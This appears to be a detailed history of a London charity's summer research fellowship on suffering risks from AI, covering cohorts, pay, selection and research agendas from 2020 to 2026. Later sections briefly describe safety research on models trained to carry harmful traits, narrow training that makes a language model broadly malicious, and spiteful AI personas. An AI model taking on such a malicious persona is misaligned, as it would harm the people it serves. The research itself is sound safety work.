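# History of the Center on Long-Term Risk Summer Research Fellowship, 2020 to 2026

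## Before the first cohort: the parent organisations and the move from Berlin to London

The Summer Research Fellowship is a paid programme of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity. Newcomers and visiting researchers spend a summer on a research project under a mentor. CLR has run it every year since 2020, mainly to help fellows advance their careers, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship* page.

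The research is about s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* describes futures in which a large share of all sentient beings live in intense misery with no way out. The staff thought the most likely route to such a future was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The idea of s-risks is a few years older than the fellowship. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor published a paper on the subject in September 2016, and Max Daniel introduced the term in a talk in Boston in June 2017.

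AI could cause suffering on that scale through malice, accident or conflict, and the organisation has worked mostly on conflict. In *Our plans for 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk worried most about threats. A powerful AI agent, or a person with an AI's help, might threaten to do something terrible to whatever an altruist cares about in order to get their way, and might sometimes follow through. Preventing this means asking, for example, when an AI can make a believable commitment, or how two AI systems could bargain without a breakdown that ruins both sides.

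Such questions draw on computer science, economics, political science and philosophy. Hardly anybody knows all four well, and those who do may not share CLR's priority. CLR therefore concentrates on longtermists, people who give great weight to the welfare of far-future generations. Even among them, s-risk has been a minority concern; the research newsletter CLR started in 2019 went to about 70 people. CLR can't expect universities to train people for its work, so it has to find people who are nearly suited to it and teach them the rest. A summer fellowship is a fairly cheap way to find out whether they can learn it.

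### Basel, Berlin, Primrose Hill

CLR's origins are Swiss and at first had little to do with AI. Students in Basel, Bern, St Gallen and Zurich ran groups with ties to GBS Switzerland, the Swiss chapter of the German foundation Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung. A directory from the foundation lists Lukas Gloor as the contact in Zurich. Effective altruism, the attempt to work out from evidence how to do the most good, became this circle's cause. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which grew out of GBS Switzerland, dates its community building from 2012. According to EAF's *ANBI Information*, GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Effektiver Altruismus* also traces EAF to GBS Switzerland.

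The research had a separate origin. In July 2013 Brian Tomasik, then at Microsoft, ran a Facebook poll to name a new organisation for the study of future suffering, which became the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). FRI became the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), though for some years it was a minor part of EAF's work. According to accounts on EAF's transparency page, EAF and its predecessors spent about 72,000 Swiss francs on FRI in 2015, or about 18 percent of their spending on their own projects, excluding grants to other charities. The rest went to animal politics, local groups and fundraising among poker players. For 2018 EAF budgeted about 318,000 francs for FRI, a third of the total and more than for any other project.

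By then the staff had left Basel. In 2015 FRI still preferred a new researcher to work from Switzerland, according to a post in the *Working At EA Organizations series*. By June 2016 the EA Newsletter was advertising EAF jobs in Berlin, so the staff probably moved in the months between. EAF kept its legal seat in Basel.

EAF narrowed its focus to s-risk more slowly, and did not entirely drop its other projects. In *Our plans for 2019*, Torges and Vollmer, then its two executive directors, announced that EAF would hand most of its community building in the German-speaking countries to other groups and stop expanding its fundraising. By the organisation's own later account, its goals were still quite unsettled at that point. During 2019 it settled on s-risk research and a community of people to do it. Even so, EAF meant to keep its poker fundraising at its existing size, and it was still looking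 for someone to take over its service for tax-deductible donations. The organisation later considered it a mistake not to have foreseen how much the change would alter everyone's daily work.

In late 2019 the team, by then six people, moved from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London. The Center on Long-Term Risk said it could attract and keep staff more easily there and would be close to other researchers in London and Oxford. Torges's study of what makes research teams productive probably also influenced the move, since one lesson the organisation took from it was that its own researchers should sit nearer to one another.

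EAF budgeted $925,000 for 2019, with 12 full-time posts, and $994,000 for 2020, with 7.4. The budget per post rose by about three quarters, from roughly $77,000 to $134,000. The move to London can't account for all of the increase, since the work had also changed and fewer people shared the fixed costs. But EAF attributed part of it to the loss of free office space and to London's living costs, which were much higher than Berlin's and would also affect anyone it brought over for a summer.

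Some people in the organisation's network opposed the move and had the impression that nobody had thought it through. The organisation conceded only that it had "in some instances" not communicated the decision very carefully, and said it had since spent time explaining its reasoning. The critics appear only in the organisation's paraphrase, and it's impossible to tell how many they were or what they would have preferred, so I would not read much into the episode either way.

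The new name followed on 6 March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that people had found "FRI" grandiose for such a small group, that British law protects the word "institute", and that outsiders could easily confuse EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate British charity. Staff and friends had considered more than 600 names. They left "suffering" out of the name because academics tended to associate the word with hands-on charity, and put it in the tagline instead. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) described CLR as the project that would carry out most of the parent's activities. EAF remained the legal entity.

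### Who started the fellowship

The first mention of a summer fellowship dates from the end of 2019, when the organisation said it was "considering" a hiring round based on its new research agenda, "as well as a summer research fellowship". It gave no dates, pay or number of places. A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* reported that the organisation had run such a fellowship "for the first time" in 2020, with nine fellows. The office had been in London since late 2019, so these documents suggest that no cohort met in Berlin.

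The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) planned the fellowship and CLR ran it, but the change was largely one of name. In 2021 EAF still counted operating CLR as its biggest activity, and it first called CLR an independent organisation in its note for 2022. EAF, a Swiss foundation, has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024.

The 2020 plans exist in two versions. EAF posted the original under its own name on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and included a section on its upcoming rebranding. The copy on CLR's site replaces "EAF" with "CLR" almost everywhere, so it refers to a "CLR Fund" and "CLR reserves" before the name existed. It also omits the section on rebranding and the mentions of poker fundraising, the donation service and a ballot initiative in Zurich. Anyone who reads only that copy will conclude that CLR was already planning a fellowship in 2019,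 although a remaining mention of a grant to "EAF, our parent organization" points to the text's origin. The sentence about the fellowship is the same in both versions.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had interns before 2020. In its *Annual Review 2017*, it acknowledged that it had hired several in the first half of that year without enough managers to supervise them properly. It offered far fewer internships in the second half and intended to continue that way in 2018. The review does not describe these internships as research posts with a project and a mentor. EAF's 2018 plans also mention "paid EA fellowships", but these were for leaders of local groups who would try out new activities in their cities. Volunteering was closer to the later fellowship as a means of recruitment. In 2015, most of EAF's small staff had started as volunteers. EAF's plans and reviews from these years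 do not mention a summer programme for visiting researchers.

### Workshops, advice and scholarships

EAF's programmes for would-be researchers in 2019 were shorter or less structured. It held three workshops on s-risks from AI. The first, in Berlin in March, lasted two days and was for junior researchers. In May, 21 people from AI laboratories and safety institutes, including DeepMind and OpenAI, met for two and a half days in the San Francisco Bay Area. A three-day workshop near London in November mixed junior and more experienced people. The Bay Area participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and thought the event was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing, though that comparison is a guess by people who had chosen to come. More relevantly, the organisation credited the workshops with shaping its research agenda and some participants' later work. Still,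 a workshop of two or three days can interest someone in a problem but is too short to show whether they can do research on it.

The second route was career advice. In 2018 EAF held more than 80 coaching sessions on careers and choice of cause. Torges and Vollmer valued the resulting changes of plan at $400,000 or more in donations to EAF, an estimate that doesn't show how many people moved towards research. In 2019 EAF advised 13 people interested in s-risk work. The 2018 figure counts sessions and the 2019 figure counts people, so they don't show whether the advising shrank.

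Scholarships also began in 2019. In July the EAF Fund, renamed the CLR Fund the next year, invited applications for about $800,000 in grants. It was willing to pay for degrees, self-study and independent research, but expected the round to suit mainly people who already knew its work. It made six grants worth $221,306 and still had $600,000 in mid-December, partly because it had not filled a grant analyst post. Even so, money for research was easier to find than people ready to use it, and a scheme for people already familiar with s-risk does little to increase their number.

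In its review of 2019, the organisation listed several shortages that a fellowship could help with, though it never explicitly made the connection. It had published less than it intended, and a fixed end date gives fellows a reason to write up their work. Hiring had also gone badly. The organisation made two job offers that year, but one candidate declined and the other appointment failed within months. It wished it had drawn on a larger pool of candidates. Those jobs were in grantmaking and operations, but a trial summer would seem to help at least as much with hiring researchers, whose work is harder to judge from an interview.

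The team had no research lead with both academic experience and management skills, and experience with the 2017 interns had shown that a group of fellows would increase the need for one. Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics and the main author of the research agenda, had joined part-time in 2019. EAF hoped he would take over the research team in mid-2020, and he was already Research Director by the March announcement.

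Most of the fellowship's later history comes from CLR's annual reviews and its calls for applications. The reviews report who took part and often where they went next. The calls describe what CLR was offering. *Announcing the 2023 CLR Summer Research Fellowship*, for instance, offers eight weeks on a project of one's own with a CLR researcher as mentor. A call doesn't prove that the summer went as advertised. Nearly all of the material in both is CLR's own account, and the reviews also appeal for donations, which gives CLR a reason to dwell on successes. However, EAF and CLR themselves disclosed the neglected interns, the failed hires and the clumsy announcement of the London move.

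## The cohorts of 2020 to 2022, from the annual reviews

In its first three years, the fellowship made offers to about one applicant in seven. CLR published the 2020 numbers in its review of that year. It published the 2021 numbers in its 2022 call for applications, *Apply to CLR as a researcher or summer research fellow!*, and the 2022 numbers in its 2023 call, *Summer Research Fellowship 2023* (2023).

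| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 67 | 79 | 81 |
| Offers | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| Offer rate | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| Summer fellows | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| Standard length | three months | twelve weeks | nine weeks |
| Monthly pay in London | unknown | £4,000 | £4,000 |

CLR's reviews and later calls don't give the pay for 2020 or the terms of that year's original call.

### 2020

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported that all 11 people offered a fellowship in 2020 accepted, but two postponed theirs to 2021. CLR didn't explain why. The pandemic seems the most likely reason, though people also postpone fellowships for degrees and jobs.

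The first cohort coincided with several staff departures at CLR. Jonas Vollmer left in June, and the chief operating officer and a part-time operations analyst also left during the year. CLR still thought the programme had gone very well, and expected to repeat it and need fewer resources the second time.

It's unclear how much of the 2020 fellowship was remote, but indirect evidence makes it likely that the fellows did much of their work from home. CLR cancelled the research workshops it had planned for that year because of COVID-19, and decided that virtual ones weren't worth the effort. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, ran its summer fellowship online for 26 researchers, according to *EA Organization Updates* (2020). In early 2021, CLR still had arrangements for remote work, and it told applicants that it would "continue" them if the offices had to stay closed.

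Michael Aird, one of the nine fellows, took part from mid-August to mid-November. In a testimonial that CLR published two years later, Aird recalled learning a lot about how to do research and being impressed by how CLR ran the programme. Aird later borrowed parts of it when helping to design another research fellowship.

CLR did not list the 2020 fellows in its review, but at least one more can be identified from its current programme page, which lists projects that people began during their fellowships. One is a set of case studies by Jia Yuan Loke on how groups have governed themselves to reduce risks from technology. Loke isn't on the 2021 or 2022 roster and had joined CLR's staff by early 2021, which leaves only 2020. The same reasoning applies to Julian Stastny, but it is slightly less certain because the project listed under Stastny's name had several authors. The other six fellows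 remain unidentified.

### The intro seminars

By the end of 2020, CLR had concluded that it needed not only to find interested people but also to help them catch up with its thinking. Catching up took a long time, and staff had mostly helped through individual calls, which didn't scale. CLR settled on an introductory seminar on s-risks to bring a group of people up to speed at once.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran two seminars in February and March 2021, with about fifteen participants each, according to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. Asked how likely they were to recommend the seminar to a like-minded friend or colleague, participants gave average answers of 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5. In February and March 2022, CLR ran two more under the name "S-Risk Intro Fellowship", with seven participants each. These participants rated their overall satisfaction at 8 out of 10, and gave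 7.7 when comparing the programme with an ideal one. The questions and scales had changed, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

The seminars took place before the summer fellowship, but CLR didn't require applicants to have attended one. The fellowship's application deadline was 15 March in 2021 and 27 February in 2022, so some participants would have had to apply before their seminar was over. Their research proposals, due several weeks later, could still have drawn on what they learned. CLR's reviews don't give the number of participants who later became fellows, so it's hard to judge how well the seminars worked as a first step toward the fellowship.

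### 2021

CLR's *Work with us (2021)* advertised the second fellowship alongside a permanent research post and a part-time job building quantitative models. The fellowship offered twelve weeks of full-time work, starting on 28 June or 26 July. Fellows would choose a project with a supervisor, meet that supervisor every week and occasionally present their work to the team. CLR would cover travel costs and pay £4,000 a month, though remote fellows might get less. The full rate is equivalent to £48,000 a year, close to the base rate for the modelling job and about four-fifths of what a permanent researcher in London commonly earned.

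Selection had three stages:

1. Applicants filled in a form and sent a CV, along with samples of their work if they had any. CLR expected this to take two or three hours.
2. Those who got through wrote a research proposal of up to two pages, and CLR paid them for the time.
3. The last stage was an interview by video call, with final decisions due by 16 April.

CLR was worried that its applicants were not diverse enough. It had the impression that people interested in s-risks were mostly white men, perhaps even more so than in effective altruism generally. In its hiring, it had begun scoring applications without knowing whose they were and lowering the bar in the early rounds. It also suspected that relying on informal networks was part of the problem, and was considering a shift towards formal programmes.

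CLR had planned for around ten fellows and took fourteen, in two groups of seven. The first group was Tristan Cook, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Euan McLean, Francis Priestland, Tom Shlomi, Rory Svarc and Gustavs Zilgalvis. The second was Lewis Hammond, Sara Haxhia, Julia Karbing, Megan Kinniment Williams, Jack Koch, Nicolas Macé and Francis Rhys Ward. If everyone kept to the advertised dates, the groups overlapped for about eight weeks. CLR's staff came to about fourteen full-time posts that year, so there may have been roughly as many fellows as staff for much of the late summer. CLR wrote that the programme ended in late October, a week or two later than the advertised terms imply.

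At least some of this cohort worked in London. Karbing called the office "such a great place to work". CLR had told applicants that it preferred fellows to come to London but would consider people who couldn't move. It didn't record how many fellows worked elsewhere.

A fifteenth person, Hadrien Pouget, spent three months at CLR in the spring. CLR counted Pouget as a fellow but not as part of either group. Pouget may have been one of the two people who had postponed from 2020, because the 2021 round didn't produce final decisions until mid-April, which is late for a spring start. Thirteen new offers and two postponed places would also account for all fifteen people who came, but only if all thirteen accepted and none of them postponed, and CLR hasn't published either fact.

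Svarc may have held the other postponed place, having received a CLR Fund grant in 2020 to build research skills before joining the 2021 cohort. This is weak evidence, because the fund also supported people who had no postponed place. CLR never named the two people, and they can't be identified with confidence from its reviews. But at least one of the fourteen summer fellows must have come through a route other than that year's thirteen offers, and a place postponed from 2020 is the simplest explanation.

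### 2022

For 2022, CLR cut the standard length to nine weeks, with start dates of 6 and 20 June, and expected to take five to ten people. It advertised the fellowship jointly with permanent research posts, as it had the year before. The monthly pay stayed the same, so a fellow on standard terms would have earned about £8,300 over the summer, down from about £11,000 in 2021. CLR now promised to cover visa costs as well as travel for those who had to relocate.

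The second stage of selection became more demanding. Applicants had three weeks to write a full proposal and sketches of two others, which CLR thought would take up to twelve hours, and they received £400 for the work. The extra sketches presumably made it harder to pass with only one well-rehearsed idea.

CLR also described in more detail who the fellowship was for. Some past fellows had been undergraduates or even high-school students with a strong interest in s-risk. Others were considering a career change, or wanted a grounding in the subject before working elsewhere. Still others had substantial research experience, perhaps a doctorate, and shared CLR's research interests without necessarily prioritizing s-risk. CLR set no minimum qualifications and said many earlier fellows had done little or no research before. For many of them, it cared more about what they learned than about immediately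 useful results.

The fellowship was also, in effect, a way to apply for a permanent research post at CLR. For outsiders, it was easier to get into than the post and close to a precondition for it. In 2020 CLR received 48 applications for the post and made three offers, two of them to people who had already started as summer fellows. In 2021 it received 64 applications and had made one offer by the following February, with two more under consideration. All three candidates had completed the fellowship first. In the joint call for 2022, CLR said it might invite less experienced applicants for the permanent post to do the fellowship instead of the usual work trial.

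For the 2022 fellowship, CLR expected more applications than in 2021 and received two more. It made ten offers. The nine fellows were Alan Chan, James Faville, Sylvester Kollin, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Nisan Stiennon, Mia Taylor, David Udell, Hjalmar Wijk and Quratul Zainab. CLR didn't explain what happened to the tenth offer. Stiennon had received a CLR Fund grant the year before for research on what it means for agents to cooperate.

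The lack of growth in applications isn't very surprising. CLR was careful about how it discussed s-risks in public, which limited its outreach, and it called the community's growth in 2022 "modest". The programme also shrank from fourteen people for twelve weeks to nine people for nine weeks, which is less than half the research time if everyone worked the standard term.

Nine weeks was only the default, so how long each fellow stayed is uncertain. When a prospective applicant pointed out that German university terms run until mid-July, CLR replied that it would consider a later start but might shorten the fellowship. Someone who insisted on both a late start and the full nine weeks would face a slightly higher bar. Fellows could also get an extension. CLR again preferred people to come to London and expected its offices to be open. Most of the cohort therefore probably worked there, though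 CLR's review of 2022 doesn't confirm this.

### What CLR was researching

Fellows chose their own projects together with a supervisor, so the staff's interests strongly influenced the fellows' research. For most of these years, the staff's main interest was still conflict between AI systems.

One of CLR's worries in 2020 was equilibrium selection. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no party can improve on by changing only its own strategy, and many bargaining problems have several. Suppose one AI system has learned to insist on equal shares and another on whatever division produces the largest total. Each would cooperate with a copy of itself, but the two might come into conflict with each other, although neither is malicious or stupid. A similar problem arises if the two systems start from different beliefs about the world. CLR thought developers might reduce the danger by coordinating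 on these features of their systems, and it began building software for experiments in which several AI agents learn side by side.

In 2021 Jesse Clifton's group developed game-theoretic models of how conflicts start. This probably helped newcomers, since CLR noted that a set of standard tools gave more people a way to contribute. By 2022 the group had moved on to possible remedies. One was the surrogate goal, an extra goal given to an AI system so that anyone who threatens it will target that goal instead of something its owners care about. The group also started testing how language models reason about conflict and cooperation.

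Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo worked on Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds. If the universe is very large, it may contain many agents who reason much as we do. If we act in ways that are good by their values, that is evidence that they are doing the same for ours, even without any contact between us. The argument suggests that we should act on a weighted compromise among the values of agents across the universe. Many theories of rational choice allow for this, but causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, mostly does not. Cooper and Kokotajlo were trying to establish whether the argument should change CLR's priorities, and they were accumulating notes faster than they could publish them.

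Kokotajlo also forecast when advanced AI would arrive and how quickly it would change the world. In the same area, Tristan Cook used the 2021 fellowship to begin a model of when a civilisation from Earth might meet aliens, a question that bears on how much future conflict there could be. Kokotajlo left for OpenAI in 2022 but continued to mentor fellows. Work on malevolent people, CLR's other focus area at the end of 2020, made less progress than planned because a key staff member was ill for most of 2021.

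Much of this research never became public. CLR believed that drawing attention to s-risks could do harm, and it kept many documents internal. Its review of 2022 names all nine fellows but mentions published work from the fellowship by only one, Kollin, who wrote two posts on decision theory.

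## The cohorts of 2023 to 2026, from the calls for applications

The fellowship became much harder to get into after 2022. Applications more than doubled in 2023 and rose again in each of the next two years, but CLR never again took as many fellows as in 2021, when it took fourteen. Its annual reviews became shorter and omit the names of the 2023 and 2024 fellows, so most of the detail for those two years comes from the calls for applications and the charity's audited accounts. The fellowship's standard length was eight weeks throughout.

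| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places planned | 3 to 10 | 6 to 12 | 2 to 4, perhaps none | not given |
| Applications | 174 | 219 | a record, but no figure | unknown |
| Offers | 13 | 10 | unknown | unknown |
| Offer rate | 7.5% | 4.6% | unknown | unknown |
| Fellows | 10 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Default start | 3 July | 17 June | 30 June | 29 June |
| Advertised monthly pay | £1,800 to £4,000 | £4,000 in London | £4,925 | £4,925 |
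| Advertised location | London | London or Berkeley | London or Berkeley | London |

### 2023

At the end of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported a sudden funding shortfall, which it blamed on "recent events". It didn't name them, but it most likely meant the collapse of FTX that November. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 percent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. Even with these savings, it had only enough money for six months, and it promised a summer fellowship only "if resources allow".

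The timing was especially bad because CLR had just spent more than half a million pounds improving its London office. According to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023), the charity had funds of £1.65 million at the end of 2022, but only £914,000 of that was cash.

The call for 2023 therefore gave a pay range of £1,800 to £4,000 a month, or about £3,300 to £7,400 over eight weeks, with the amount depending on CLR's finances when it made its final offers. The number of places also depended on funding, and CLR now only "hoped" to cover travel and visa costs, which it had promised to cover the year before. Fellows would still get a share of the staff benefits, including £625 for health expenses and £375 for professional development.

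CLR hasn't published what it finally paid, but the full £4,000 seems likely. It made 13 offers that May and ten fellows came, the most it had planned for, so it evidently had more money by then than it had feared. It finished the year with a surplus of just over £1 million. CLR's programme page in spring 2025 also gave £4,000 as the usual pay in London. Still, some of the year's income may have arrived after the offers went out, and CLR may have paid less than usual that year.

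The planned savings didn't reduce CLR's total spending either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* (2026) describes the 2023 budget as significantly smaller than 2022's, but the Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows that spending rose from £1.72 million to £2.01 million. Most of the increase was an accounting charge, because CLR had decided to leave its office at the end of 2024 and had to write off the recent improvements to it.

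CLR didn't explain why applications rose from 81 to 174. The general rise in interest in AI safety after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 probably mattered more than pay or outreach. Pay can't be the reason, since the terms were worse than in 2022. Outreach is a weak explanation because CLR's community-building staff left during the year and, as Clifton wrote in the review of 2023, uncertain funding prevented CLR from replacing them immediately.

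The call listed six mentors and the topics they wanted to supervise, most of which were theoretical. Anthony DiGiovanni proposed work in open-source game theory, which studies agents that can read each other's code before acting. DiGiovanni was especially interested in safe Pareto improvements, changes in how agents bargain that make conflict less harmful without shifting anyone's bargaining position. Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo offered Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, and Abram Demski offered decision theory and the foundations of agency. Caspar Oesterheld referred applicants to a personal website and blog. Only Clifton mentioned language models, as one topic among several.

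Some of this supervision came from outside CLR. Kokotajlo was at OpenAI, and Oesterheld was also an external researcher. CLR's 2023 accounts include about £5,000 for the travel and accommodation of a volunteer who mentored fellows.

### 2024

By the end of 2023, CLR was considering moving some of its staff to the San Francisco Bay Area, where far more AI research takes place. Clifton expected a decision in the first quarter of 2024. When the call for applications came out in February, CLR still hadn't decided whether to hold the fellowship in London or Berkeley, and the application form asked applicants which would suit them. CLR planned to choose the location by early to mid-April, around the time it selected the fellows. It offered £4,000 a month in London and said it might pay more in Berkeley.

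Despite the uncertainty, CLR received 219 applications for six to twelve places and made ten offers. Ten fellows joined for two months that summer, according to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), so everyone offered a place seems to have accepted.

It's unclear where the cohort worked, but at least some of them were probably in London, since CLR describes the fellowship on its current programme page as "typically" held there. CLR kept its old London office until late 2024 and had a Berkeley office by March 2025, but it hasn't published when the Berkeley office opened. Its accounts are weak evidence for an opening in 2024. CLR spent £602,000 on rent and maintenance that year, about £185,000 more than the lease payments it had already committed to, compared with a gap of about £53,000 in 2023. A Berkeley office could explain the larger gap, but so could the costs of moving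 within London.

The mentors' interests had changed considerably in a year. Mia Taylor, Julian Stastny and Clifton all wanted to supervise evaluations, which are tests of an AI model's behaviour and abilities. They wanted to test for beliefs and preferences that would make a model more likely to get into conflicts. Taylor also wanted to find out which kinds of training encourage or suppress such traits. Stastny suggested building models with a harmful trait to check whether the tests would detect it.

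Tristan Cook offered old and new topics, including how proposals to pause AI development would affect the chance of several powerful AI systems emerging together. Another topic was whether language models could be organised to reduce the danger of commitment races, in which each side in a conflict hurries to commit to a tough position before the other does.

Game theory remained on the list, to be supervised jointly by DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé, who now also wanted to know how to implement safe Pareto improvements in ordinary AI systems. Oesterheld was still available as a mentor, and David Althaus offered projects on malevolent and fanatical people. But Cooper, Kokotajlo and Demski were no longer mentors, and Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds remained only as one of Cook's topics. Macé, Cook and Taylor had all been fellows, and Stastny probably had too, so about half of the mentors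 were former fellows.

CLR has not published a roster for 2023 or 2024. Its programme page includes two former fellows, Niels Warncke and Neil Crawford, who are not on the rosters for 2021, 2022, 2025 or 2026. Warncke recalled learning how to do good empirical research, which fits 2023 or 2024 much better than 2020. Crawford's fellowship project, on whether to expect the future to be good, is on CLR's list of research from 2024, so Crawford was probably in one of these two cohorts as well.

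The introductory course on s-risks had 24 participants in early 2023 and 23 in early 2024. In both years it finished before the fellowship's application deadline, so participants no longer had to apply halfway through the course.

### 2025

Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, explaining in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (Clifton, 2025) that the arguments for "cluelessness" had become more and more convincing. On this view, nobody can tell whether an attempt to reduce s-risks will, on balance, lower or raise the expected amount of suffering, because the long-run effects are too hard to predict and the outcomes in question are very unlikely.

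The three other members of the conceptual research team, DiGiovanni, Macé and Anni Leskelä, had come to a similar view, but the board and the rest of the staff had not. Cook became managing director and Taylor interim research director. They took the arguments seriously but thought CLR should continue.

This affected the fellowship because three of the eight mentors listed in 2024 now doubted that the work they had been supervising did any good. Clifton also went part-time. CLR never said that these changes caused the shortage of mentors that followed, but they probably contributed to it.

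The new directors moved most of the research to experiments on language models. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) argued that many promising technical measures against s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers. They concluded that CLR needed a reputation among these groups, which it could earn more easily with experiments that outsiders could judge. Because this argument is partly about influence, it would hold to some extent even if the experiments taught CLR little about s-risks. A year earlier, Clifton had written that it was "a bit unclear" how much CLR could learn from existing language models about the future systems it wants to influence.

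Taylor and Cook considered three subjects for the experiments: how models behave in long interactions with each other, how AI assistants could contribute to research on strategy, and model personas. By the summer CLR had settled on personas. A model persona is a stable character, with its own traits and preferences, that a language model shows in its behaviour. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it malicious in general. CLR wanted to know how such personas arise, since a spiteful or sadistic AI would have a motive to cause suffering.

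A smaller project, called strategic readiness, was closer to Clifton's worry. It was about the conditions under which a measure against s-risks would work reliably and those under which it might backfire.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published its call, *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* (2025), on 26 March. CLR offered two to four places but warned that there might be none, because it had too few mentors and didn't yet know how its next round of permanent hiring would turn out. The call still listed research areas but no longer listed mentors. The monthly stipend rose by 23 percent to £4,925, or about £9,100 for the summer. CLR now described itself as "remote-first", with offices in London and Berkeley, and preferred fellows to work in the same place as their mentor. In practice, Berkeley was open mainly to people who could already work in the United States, since CLR was unlikely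 to be able to sponsor American visas.

Earlier calls treated undergraduates, career changers and visiting doctoral students as equally suitable. In 2025 CLR mainly wanted people who were seriously considering a move into s-risk research, perhaps at CLR itself, and said that others would probably face a higher bar. But it also encouraged applications from people who knew little about s-risks but wanted to do experiments on AI. It looked for programming experience in applicants for these projects.

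Four fellows started at the end of June. Anders Cairns-Woodruff, Arun Jose and Daniel Tan worked on model personas, and Matt Hampton worked on strategic readiness. A month later the cohort's research director, Taylor (2025), announced in *Summer Update 2025* plans to leave for Forethought, another research organisation, partly because of ethical differences with CLR. Taylor stayed until the end of August to see the fellowship through. Warncke then took over the empirical research, and Tan joined that team after the fellowship.

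The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) presents the small cohort as a choice made to ensure good mentoring and a high standard for hiring. The earlier call for applications had described a shortage of mentors. Both accounts could be true, since a larger cohort would have given the same few mentors more fellows to supervise. The review also reports a record number of applications without giving the figure, which must have been above 219, so fewer than 2 percent of applicants became fellows. The review counts this as the fifth fellowship, but it was the sixth by CLR's own list of past years.

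### Proposals and tests

A much shorter application form may partly explain the record. In 2023, as in 2021, the first stage was a form that took two or three hours. Applicants who passed had two weeks to write a research proposal of up to two pages and a list of further ideas. CLR expected this to take up to 12 hours and paid £250 for it, down from £400 for similar work in 2022. An interview followed. The 2024 round was the same, except that the payment rose to £350.

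In 2025 the first stage was a form that applicants could complete in five minutes. The second was a set of written questions that took one to three hours, and the third was a research test of about eight hours, for which CLR paid £350. Applicants for empirical work then presented their results at the interview.

The 2023 design gave people who already knew the field a large advantage over talented newcomers. CLR assumed that applicants knew its work even in its estimate for the first form. To write a good proposal, candidates had to know which questions were open and which of those a mentor might want to supervise, because mentors' interest was a significant part of the decision.

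The 2025 design was better for programmers. CLR said it had shortened the first round to attract people less familiar with its research. A test also compares candidates more directly, at least if they all do similar tasks. But it reveals less about whether someone can find a worthwhile question, which was a large part of the fellowship when everyone designed their own project. A theorist with an original idea and little experimental experience would probably have preferred the old system.

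The new process also took less of applicants' time. An applicant who reached the interview could have spent up to about 15 hours on the earlier stages in 2023, and about 9 to 11 in 2025. For the main task, CLR paid roughly £21 an hour in 2023, if it took the full 12 hours, and £44 in 2025. The biggest difference was for applicants rejected at the first stage, who could spend as little as five minutes applying instead of a morning. But a form this quick to fill in will also attract less committed applicants, so the competition in 2025 was probably not quite as fierce as it looks from the numbers.

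### 2026 and the next round

CLR kept the four stages, test payment and stipend the same for 2026. In *Summer Research Fellowship 2026*, CLR again said it preferred fellows to be in London, but was willing to discuss remote work with strong candidates for whom travel would be inconvenient. The call no longer mentioned an office in Berkeley and didn't repeat the previous year's warning about a lack of mentors. It gave no target number of places or figures for past applications.

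Model personas were the main priority. Fellows in this area could bring their own proposal, take one of CLR's suggested questions or join a staff member's existing project. CLR was also open to work on safe Pareto improvements, including tests of how well language models reason about them. It expected to take at most one fellow for s-risk macrostrategy, the study of which broad approaches would reliably reduce s-risks, and wanted that person to already know its work.

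In 2026, CLR still required no formal qualifications, but for the empirical projects it now mainly sought people with research experience, preferably with language models. Strong technical skills could make up for a lack of research experience. CLR had reassured applicants in every call from 2023 to 2025 that many past fellows had done little or no research before, but it dropped that sentence in 2026.

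Eight fellows started in June, twice as many as the year before. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists six of them under model personas: Fadi Benzaima, Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt, June Hunter, Jord Nguyen, Benjamin Sturgeon and Alejandro Wainstock. Ching Lam Choi worked on safe Pareto improvements, and Cadence James was the only fellow in macrostrategy. The update doesn't describe the fellows' individual projects. Around the same time, CLR decided to narrow its research on personas to malevolent ones.

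Mentors may still have been scarce. Choi's mentor was Nathaniel Sauerberg, a 2022 fellow who was working outside CLR, and the update describes CLR's own capacity for research on safe Pareto improvements as very limited. Tan had been on sabbatical from the personas team since May, although Vili Kohonen joined it in June. In the first half of the year, CLR's researchers had also taken on 15 people through SPAR, a separate mentoring programme, nearly twice as many as in the summer cohort.

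CLR also planned a four-week online course on safe Pareto improvements for August, which would help it judge candidates for future research posts. In June it launched a Research Affiliates programme for people who want to independently pursue their own ideas about s-risks, including ideas outside its current agendas. The programme replaces some of what the fellowship had offered visiting researchers with their own interests.

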